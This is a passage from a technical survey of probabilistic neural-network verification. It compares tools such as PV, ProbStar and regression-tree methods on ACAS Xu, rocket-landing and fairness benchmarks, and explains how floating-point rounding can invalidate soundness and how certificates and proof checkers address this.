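regions. Doubling the layer to 100 neurons would raise the limit to about 79 million. On each region, the next layer again cuts along at most 50 hyperplanes. The limit for all six layers is therefore 2,369,936⁶, or about 2 × 10³⁸.

StarV's 376,352 output sets for property 2 on network 1-6 are fewer than the first layer alone could create. One reason is that a hyperplane splits the input set only if it passes through the set, and a safety property often covers a small part of the input space. If only 20 of the 50 hyperplanes cross the input set, the first layer can create at most 21,700 pieces, and if only ten do, at most 638. Many hyperplanes also cross each other outside the set, which reduces the number of pieces. In later layers, the pieces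 are already small, so most neurons are either active or inactive on a whole piece and don't split it.

### How the number of boxes grows

For a verifier that uses boxes, the cost depends mainly on the boundary between safe and violating inputs. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a d-dimensional unit cube and the boundary is a surface with an area of about 1. If the verifier cuts the cube into boxes with sides of length w, roughly 1/w^(d−1) boxes touch the surface. Each has volume w^d, so their total volume is about w. To reduce the undecided mass to ε, the verifier needs w ≈ ε and therefore about

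ε^−(d−1)

boxes along the boundary. For five inputs and ε = 0.01, this is 100 million boxes. Storing their corners in double precision would take 8 GB. With nine inputs, the number rises to 10¹⁶. With one input it doesn't grow at all, which is why the running example only ever had two undecided boxes at the boundary.

The estimate leaves out constants that can be large. Bound propagation also fails to decide some boxes that lie near the boundary without touching it. If this makes the undecided layer twice as thick, the verifier needs boxes half as wide to reach the same ε, and the number of undecided boxes grows by a factor of 2^d, or 32 for five inputs. But a boundary that depends on only two of five inputs needs about 100 boxes instead of 100 million, if the verifier cuts along those two.

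We can check the estimate against published results for PV. Boetius and colleagues computed bounds on the violation rate for ACAS Xu property 2, with all five inputs uniformly distributed, and recorded the bounds after different running times.

| Network | Interval after 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | Width after 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | [0.17%, 2.92%] | [0.61%, 2.26%] | [1.12%, 1.75%] | 0.63 points |
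| 4-9 | [0.00%, 3.31%] | [0.00%, 1.55%] | [0.08%, 0.29%] | 0.21 points |
| 5-8 | [0.90%, 4.13%] | [1.55%, 3.10%] | [1.97%, 2.57%] | 0.60 points |

If the time is proportional to the number of boxes, an interval's width should shrink with the fourth root of the time, so running for an hour instead of a minute should make it 2.8 times narrower. The intervals for networks 4-3 and 5-8 became 2.6 times narrower. The interval for 4-9 became 7.4 times narrower, perhaps because violations are rare there and slightly tighter bounds were enough to prove many boxes safe. At the predicted rate, making the one-hour interval for 4-3 ten times narrower would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year.

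### Running times against earlier tools

Boetius and colleagues ran PV on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-4820K processor, 32 GB of memory and no GPU. They compared it with four other verifiers.

| Benchmark | Network | Inputs that vary | PV | Other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | One layer of 1 or 2 neurons | 2 to 3 | Median 4 s, maximum 17 s | FairSquare: median 44 s, maximum 657 s |
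| ACAS Xu robustness | Six layers of 50 neurons | 2 | Mean 21 s, maximum 209 s | SpaceScanner: mean 33 min |
| ACAS Xu property 2 | Six layers of 50 neurons | 5 | Intervals 0.21 to 0.63 points wide after 1 h | ProVe_SLR: "exact" rate after 4.6 to 12.4 h |
| ACAS Xu property 2 | Six layers of 50 neurons | 5 | Upper bounds of 2.92% to 4.13% after 10 s | ε-ProVe: upper bounds of 0.73% to 4.52% after 20 to 65 s |

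The comparison with FairSquare is the most direct, since both tools were tested on the same problems and the same computer. The table's times cover only the problems that both solved, which favours FairSquare, since PV solved four more within the 15-minute limit. But these networks are tiny, so the comparison shows little about larger ones.

The SpaceScanner time comes from its developers, who used more powerful hardware, so the difference in computers doesn't explain PV's advantage. But the test inputs differ, because Boetius and colleagues had no access to the training data and drew 25 reference points at random. For each point, PV bounded the probabilities of the five possible advisories. Only the first two inputs varied, by up to 5% of their range, so the boundary was at most a curve in a plane. The mean time of 21 seconds therefore gives little indication of how long verification would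 take with all five inputs varying.

ProVe_SLR's times also come from its developers, who used more powerful hardware. Its rates of 1.43%, 0.15% and 2.20% all lie inside PV's one-hour intervals. The choice between the tools depends on whether the user needs a single value or can accept an interval about half a percentage point wide.

ε-ProVe ran on the same computer as PV, but its upper bounds hold with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty. After ten seconds, PV already had a lower upper bound on networks 4-3 and 5-8. On 4-9, ε-ProVe reached 0.73% in 20 seconds, while PV's bound after a minute was still 1.55%. Over a larger set of 36 cases, PV was both faster and tighter in 13. A certain bound can therefore take less time than a statistical one, but this was not the usual result.

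Boetius and colleagues created MiniACSIncome, a set of eight fairness problems based on US census data, to find PV's limits. The smallest problem has one input variable, sex, and the largest adds seven more, including age, education and working hours. In each problem, PV must determine whether a network with ten neurons satisfies demographic parity. It solved the problems with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes each, but did not finish the eight-variable problem within the one-hour limit.

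All the variables are discrete, so a program could also test every combination of values. Testing them all was faster than PV with up to three variables. Four variables have 38,000 combinations, and eight have 2.4 billion.

With four variables, Boetius and colleagues also tried networks with a single layer of up to 10,000 neurons and networks with ten layers of ten neurons. Network size hardly affected PV's running time. But the larger networks were no better than the small ones at predicting income, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple. PV could take much longer on a network that needs its neurons to represent a complicated boundary.

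### Regression trees against ProbStar and branch and bound

Li and colleagues compared their method, which uses regression trees to place the cuts, with ProbStar and a basic branch-and-bound method. They used a server with an Intel Xeon E5-2678 v3 processor and an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU. In the parallel runs, their method used the GPU, while ProbStar could use only the processor. The table gives the interval widths and parallel running times for selected ACAS Xu networks and all the rocket-landing problems.

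| Problem | Width, regression trees | Time (s) | Width, ProbStar | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1-6 | 0.015 | 47 | 0.063 | 316 |
| ACAS Xu 2-9 | 0.046 | 249 | 0.120 | 747 |
| ACAS Xu 3-1 | 0.049 | 190 | 0.056 | 274 |
| ACAS Xu 3-7 | 0.076 | 386 | 0.086 | 465 |
| Rocket 0, property 1 | 0.652 | 34 | 0.715 | 141 |
| Rocket 0, property 2 | 0.265 | 24 | 0.832 | 225 |
| Rocket 1, property 1 | 0.231 | 19 | 0.554 | 225 |
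| Rocket 1, property 2 | 0.079 | 13 | 0.357 | 117 |

The new method was faster and gave a narrower interval on all nine ACAS Xu networks tested and all four rocket problems. It was still 2.3 to 23 times faster on ACAS Xu without parallel computing, so the speedup didn't come entirely from the GPU.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Li and colleagues chose the method's settings by trying 250 combinations on network 1-6, and the running times don't include this search. Network 1-6 is also where the method's lead over ProbStar was largest. On the other eight networks, the parallel version was between 1.1 and 3 times faster.

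Some of the width probably comes from truncating the input set. On two other networks, the method's intervals were 0.0135 and 0.0136 wide, just above the 0.0134 of probability outside ProbStar's truncated input set, which suggests that the method started from the same set. If so, only about 0.002 of the 0.015 width for network 1-6 came from undecided boxes, and further splitting inside the set could not have brought the width below 0.0134.

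The basic branch-and-bound method reached the two-hour limit on all nine ACAS Xu networks, which means only that some undecided box still had a probability above 0.00001. Li and colleagues don't list the intervals it had computed by then.

A second experiment is more informative because it reports the intervals. It used nine networks with tanh activations, trained to imitate the ACAS Xu networks, and limited each run to 30 minutes. Branch and bound finished on two networks, in 1,413 and 1,020 seconds, compared with 68 and 60 seconds for the regression-tree method. On the other seven, branch and bound reached the time limit with intervals 0.04 to 0.23 wide. The regression-tree method finished on all seven, with intervals 0.018 to 0.078 wide.

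The branch-and-bound method always split boxes along their longest side instead of using PV's faster BaBSB rule, so these results don't show whether regression trees are faster than PV with BaBSB.

### Networks with more inputs

The rocket controllers have nine inputs, the most in any of these comparisons between sound methods. On one problem, the regression-tree method stopped after 34 seconds with an interval still 0.65 wide, because no undecided box had a probability above 0.001. A longer run with a lower threshold would narrow the interval, but by the estimate for boxes, halving the width with nine inputs takes about 2⁸ = 256 times as many boxes. ProbStar's exact analysis of the same networks took between 25 minutes and 3.6 hours, which suggests that listing pieces can be the better choice for a small network with many inputs.

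Exact counting reached its limit even earlier. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* tested a counter that calls an ordinary verifier on smaller and smaller boxes, using an Intel i7-9700K processor and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super GPU. On networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, it took between 3.3 and 3.9 hours. With five or ten inputs, it did not finish on any network within 24 hours.

The same experiments included CountingProVe, a randomized method that repeatedly discards part of the input space and counts the violations in what remains. With ten inputs, it took five hours to produce an interval about 3 percentage points wide. The proof guarantees only 98.4% confidence for both ends of the interval together, because each end can be wrong with probability 0.8%, although the stated confidence is at least 99%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of this width at 99% confidence from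 about 12,000 random samples, which a computer can process in less than a second.

Image classifiers have far more inputs. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, which makes the estimated number of boxes 10¹⁵⁶⁶ at ε = 0.01. The actual number could be much smaller if the boundary depended on only a few pixels, but none of these comparisons tests a sound method on such a network.

Boetius and colleagues consider splitting on neurons promising because the best ordinary verifiers rely on it. But with hundreds of inputs, computing the probability of even one of the resulting polytopes can be as hard as the volume problem above.

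## Rounding errors and checkable results

The proofs of soundness and convergence treat every weight, bound and probability as a real number. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 in double precision and 7 in single precision), so they round most results. A verifier can therefore report a false interval even though its soundness theorem is correct. Boetius and colleagues note that an implementation of PV must accommodate rounding errors when it computes the probabilities of boxes. They do not address this in their paper, but they write that their approach can be extended to do so. Their soundness theorem also assumes valid output bounds, which rounding can invalidate.

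### Where rounding can break a guarantee

**Output bounds near zero.** Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and a network computes y = 0.417·ReLU(x) for a standard normal x, with outputs above 0.5 counting as violations. At x = 1.2 the true output is 0.5004, which the machine rounds to 0.500. It therefore computes a lower bound of zero on g = 0.5 − y for inputs up to 1.2 and labels them all safe. But violations begin at x = 1.1990, so the reported upper bound of P(x > 1.2) = 0.1151 is below the true violation probability p of 0.1153.

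In double precision, the mislabelled strip would be so thin that it held almost no probability. Rounding has a larger effect if g is close to zero on a whole piece. If the limit on y in the running example is 0 instead of 0.5, g is zero on the middle piece. A rounding error that turned this zero into −10⁻¹⁷ would add 0.8186 to the violating total.

Exact reachability uses linear programs to find the smallest and largest values, l and u, that enter a ReLU on each piece. Solvers usually work in floating point and allow small errors, often around 10⁻⁶. If the true value of u is 10⁻⁷ but the solver returns zero, the algorithm doesn't split the piece and uses the wrong formula wherever the neuron is active. If the solver wrongly reports that a piece is empty, the algorithm leaves out all of that piece's probability.

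Widening each range by a proven bound on the solver's error prevents missed splits, and the extra splits this causes are usually harmless. But if a neuron is zero everywhere on a piece, splitting on it would count the piece twice, so an implementation must check for such neurons before widening the ranges.

In single precision, adjacent numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If the safe total S is in this range and the verifier adds a box with probability 4 × 10⁻⁸, S rises by 6 × 10⁻⁸. After a million such boxes, S is 0.02 too high, and the upper bound 1 − S may be false. Boxes with probabilities below 3 × 10⁻⁸ add nothing, so the interval stays sound but stops narrowing.

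Double precision makes this problem very small. For StarV's 80,621 unsafe sets on ACAS Xu network 1-6, rounding during the addition changes the total by less than one part in 100 billion. Errors in integrating over the individual sets matter far more.

### Keeping the interval sound

Most processors can round a result down or up instead of to the nearest number. *Outward rounding* uses this to make sure that every error widens the interval:

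1. Round the lower bound on g down and the upper bound up, and label a region only if these bounds settle the sign of g.
2. Round the probability of each violating region down, and round their sum L down.
3. Do the same for the safe regions and their sum S, then round 1 − S up.

On the three-digit machine, the bounds on the output at x = 1.2 are now 0.500 and 0.501, so the machine no longer labels this input safe. It can prove that inputs up to 1.19 are safe and that inputs from 1.21 upwards are violations. It can't decide the inputs between 1.19 and 1.21, and it can't divide that range any further than at 1.20, the only number it can represent there. Even if it computed the probabilities without error, its interval for the probability of a violation would stop narrowing at [0.1131, 0.1170]. With rounding, the interval from a convergent method thus has a minimum width that more running time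 can't reduce.

Rounding also makes an exact method inexact. In the running example, p is the sum of two tail probabilities, which are 0.0062097 and 0.0668072 to seven decimal places. The three-digit machine gives the following results.

| Rounding | P(x < −2.5) | P(x > 1.5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.00620 | 0.0668 | 0.0730 |
| To nearest | 0.00621 | 0.0668 | 0.0730 |
| Up | 0.00621 | 0.0669 | 0.0732 |

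Rounding to the nearest number gives 0.0730, which is not p. Outward rounding gives the sound interval [0.0730, 0.0732]. L and U can be equal only if no step needs rounding. In double precision the interval would be a few times 10⁻¹⁷ wide, provided the program has equally tight guaranteed bounds on the error function. This is precise enough for any practical purpose, but it does not give p exactly.

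Researchers have already taken this approach in probabilistic model checking, which computes probabilities for systems that move randomly between states. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, warns that rounding errors can accumulate in ways that are hard to predict, and uses directed rounding to keep the results correct. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) goes further by giving a machine-checked proof for an algorithm that computes lower and upper bounds on such probabilities. The proof shows that the algorithm is sound and converges with real numbers, but for the floating-point version it shows only soundness.

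**Exact rational arithmetic** avoids rounding. Every floating-point weight is a fraction, and a ReLU network with such weights produces fractions when its inputs are fractions. If x is uniform on [−3, 3] in the running example, a program that uses fractions can return L = U = 1/3, while the tightest interval the three-digit machine can return is [0.333, 0.334]. For a Gaussian input, the program still has to bound the error function between two fractions.

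Rational arithmetic also slows down as its fractions gain digits with every multiplication. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) describes it as prohibitively slow for bounding how much large weight matrices can stretch their inputs. His method uses double precision and tracks the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster and provably never underestimates the stretch.

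**A proved error term** lets the verifier use ordinary rounding and correct the result afterwards. If the computed sums can be wrong by at most e, the verifier reports [L − e, U + e]. For n non-negative numbers added in double precision, the error is at most about n × 10⁻¹⁶ times the sum. This correction covers errors in probabilities and sums, but it doesn't cover a wrong label, which may shift a bound by the probability of a whole region. To allow for an error of at most e in g, the verifier should label a region safe only if the computed lower bound on g is at least e, and violating only if the computed upper bound is below −e.

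### The network as a function and as a running program

These remedies give sound bounds for the network as a mathematical function. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so it computes a slightly different function, whose violation probability may differ.

The SoftSign activation, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease when computed in single precision. At x = 15 the program returns 0.9375, but at x = 15.00000286 it returns 0.93749994. Bound propagation takes an increasing function's value at the lower end of a range as its minimum, so a bound that is correct for the function can be wrong for the program.

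The order of operations also affects the result. Evaluated from left to right in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Outward-rounded interval arithmetic in the second order returns [1, 1], which contains the real-number result but not the 0 computed in the first order. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this problem is general. Interval arithmetic is guaranteed to bound the deployed network's output if it follows the same fixed order and rounding rules, but not if the order is unknown or can vary. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. If it varies between runs, an input may violate the property only some of the time, so the analyst must decide what counts as a violation. The cautious choice is to count every input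 for which some possible run violates the property.

A bound on the difference between the function and the program makes it possible to extend a result about the function to the program. If the program's value of g is always within δ of the real-number value, the program's violation probability lies between P(g < −δ) and P(g < δ). In the running example, δ = 0.001 gives the interval [0.0728, 0.0732]. If the limit on y is 0 instead, g is zero on the whole middle piece, and the interval widens to [0.181, 1].

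Murray proves such a bound on the difference for yes-or-no robustness certificates, which guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same under any change to the input up to a given size. He first searched for certificates that were correct for the function but false for the program. He found some on three normally trained image classifiers, but only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none at the standard sizes of 0.141 to 0.3. Accounting for rounding only slightly reduced the share of images that were both certified and correctly classified, except on one model. So rounding may rarely change a result for ordinary networks, although a search can't prove this.

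However, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that deliberately constructed networks can lead verifiers to give false guarantees. Szász and colleagues and Murray showed the same.

Verifying the program's code directly would avoid the gap, but current tools aren't ready for this. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, and left the rest undecided.

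Competitions for ordinary verifiers face the same problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes new rules for checking counterexamples. The organizers run each proposed counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program. The input must meet its constraints exactly. If the output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count as proof that another tool is wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs very close to the boundary may still give a different result on another implementation.

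### What an independently checkable result would contain

Few users can inspect a verifier's code. It is easier to trust a result that comes with a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. For a sound interval, the certificate would need to state the network, the input distribution and the property, and contain:

- a list of the regions labelled safe or violating, with their exact boundaries
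- a proof of each label
- evidence that the regions don't overlap
- a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of each region.

The checker adds the lower bounds for the violating regions to get L, and subtracts the sum of the lower bounds for the safe regions from 1 to get U, so it doesn't need the undecided regions.

In the running example, a certificate could list the inputs from −2 to 1.5 as safe and those from 1.75 upwards as violating. The checker would confirm both labels and report the interval [0.0400, 0.0896], which is wider than necessary, but nobody has to trust the program that found the regions.

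Linear inequalities can prove a label on a single piece. To prove that every x from 1.75 upwards is a violation, suppose one of them is safe. Then x − 1 ≤ 0.5, so x ≤ 1.5, and also −x ≤ −1.75. Adding these two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.25, which is impossible. In general, if the constraints Cα ≤ d contradict each other, there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with

λᵀC = 0 and λ·d < 0.

This is Farkas' lemma. Finding the multipliers requires solving a linear program, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition, which software can do exactly with fractions. Such a certificate can also prove that a piece is empty.

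A record of the cuts lets the checker rule out overlaps without comparing every pair of regions, which would be slow because 100,000 boxes form about five billion pairs. If the checker starts with the whole input space and repeats each cut, the resulting boxes can meet only at their faces.

### What proof-producing verifiers deliver

Existing proof-producing verifiers decide yes-or-no questions, and whether a region's label is correct is such a question. A region is safe if it contains no violating input, and violating if it contains no safe input. A verifier can therefore certify either label if it can prove that a region contains no input with a given property.

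*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a verifier that records its case splits as a tree. A checker then goes through the tree and confirms each final case by combining linear constraints. If a rounding error made the verifier miss a counterexample, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

The checker also has to be reliable. Marabou, a widely used verifier, had a C++ checker whose floating-point calculations raised doubts about its reliability. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics it relies on, including its use of Farkas' lemma (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an earlier design that uses infinitely precise arithmetic and offers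 several modes, because greater reliability usually makes checking slower.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap between a network's mathematical function and the program that computes it. It defines a network once in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant, and can interpret that definition with real numbers, single-precision numbers or intervals. Lean then checks bounds computed by outside tools such as CROWN. The code that runs on graphics processors remains unverified, a limit the paper states explicitly.

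These checkers check only the labels, but a probabilistic certificate also needs checks on overlaps, probabilities and sums. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that solvers with probabilistic guarantees will soon face the same lack of proof certification as ordinary solvers.

### ScenicProver: combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, certify whole systems, such as a car with automatic braking. The user divides the system into components and writes a contract for each, which states what the component guarantees under which conditions. Three kinds of evidence can support a contract:

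- a proof that Lean 4 checks
- random simulations, which give a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, at a stated confidence
- an assumption, for instance a manufacturer's specification.

ScenicProver combines the contracts and records the evidence for the final result. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least 0.99 and 0.96, both hold with probability at least 0.95.

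In the braking example, proofs and sensor specifications covered 35% of the simulated situations, so all the tests could go to the other 65%. After eight hours, ScenicProver gave a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car keeps its distance, compared with 91.55% from testing the system as a whole. Both bounds have 99.8% confidence, so they are probably sound but not guaranteed to be.

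For their final result, Vin and colleagues assume that the sensors meet their specifications and that the brakes work as stated with probability at least 99%. The guarantee applies to the simulator, and they leave its differences from the real world to future work. They also assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, which may not be true when the same simulations support several contracts. This matters little here because the error probabilities of two results with 99.9% confidence add up to at most 0.2%, so both are correct with probability at least 99.8% even without independence.

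The Lean proofs cover only simple components written in a loop-free part of the modelling language. The braking example represents the machine-learning camera as the true distance plus random noise, so the proofs and tests don't cover a neural network. Vin and colleagues plan to add neural network analysis. A sound interval from a probabilistic verifier could then serve as evidence for a component's contract, if the contract used the same input distribution and the interval accounted for rounding in the deployed network.
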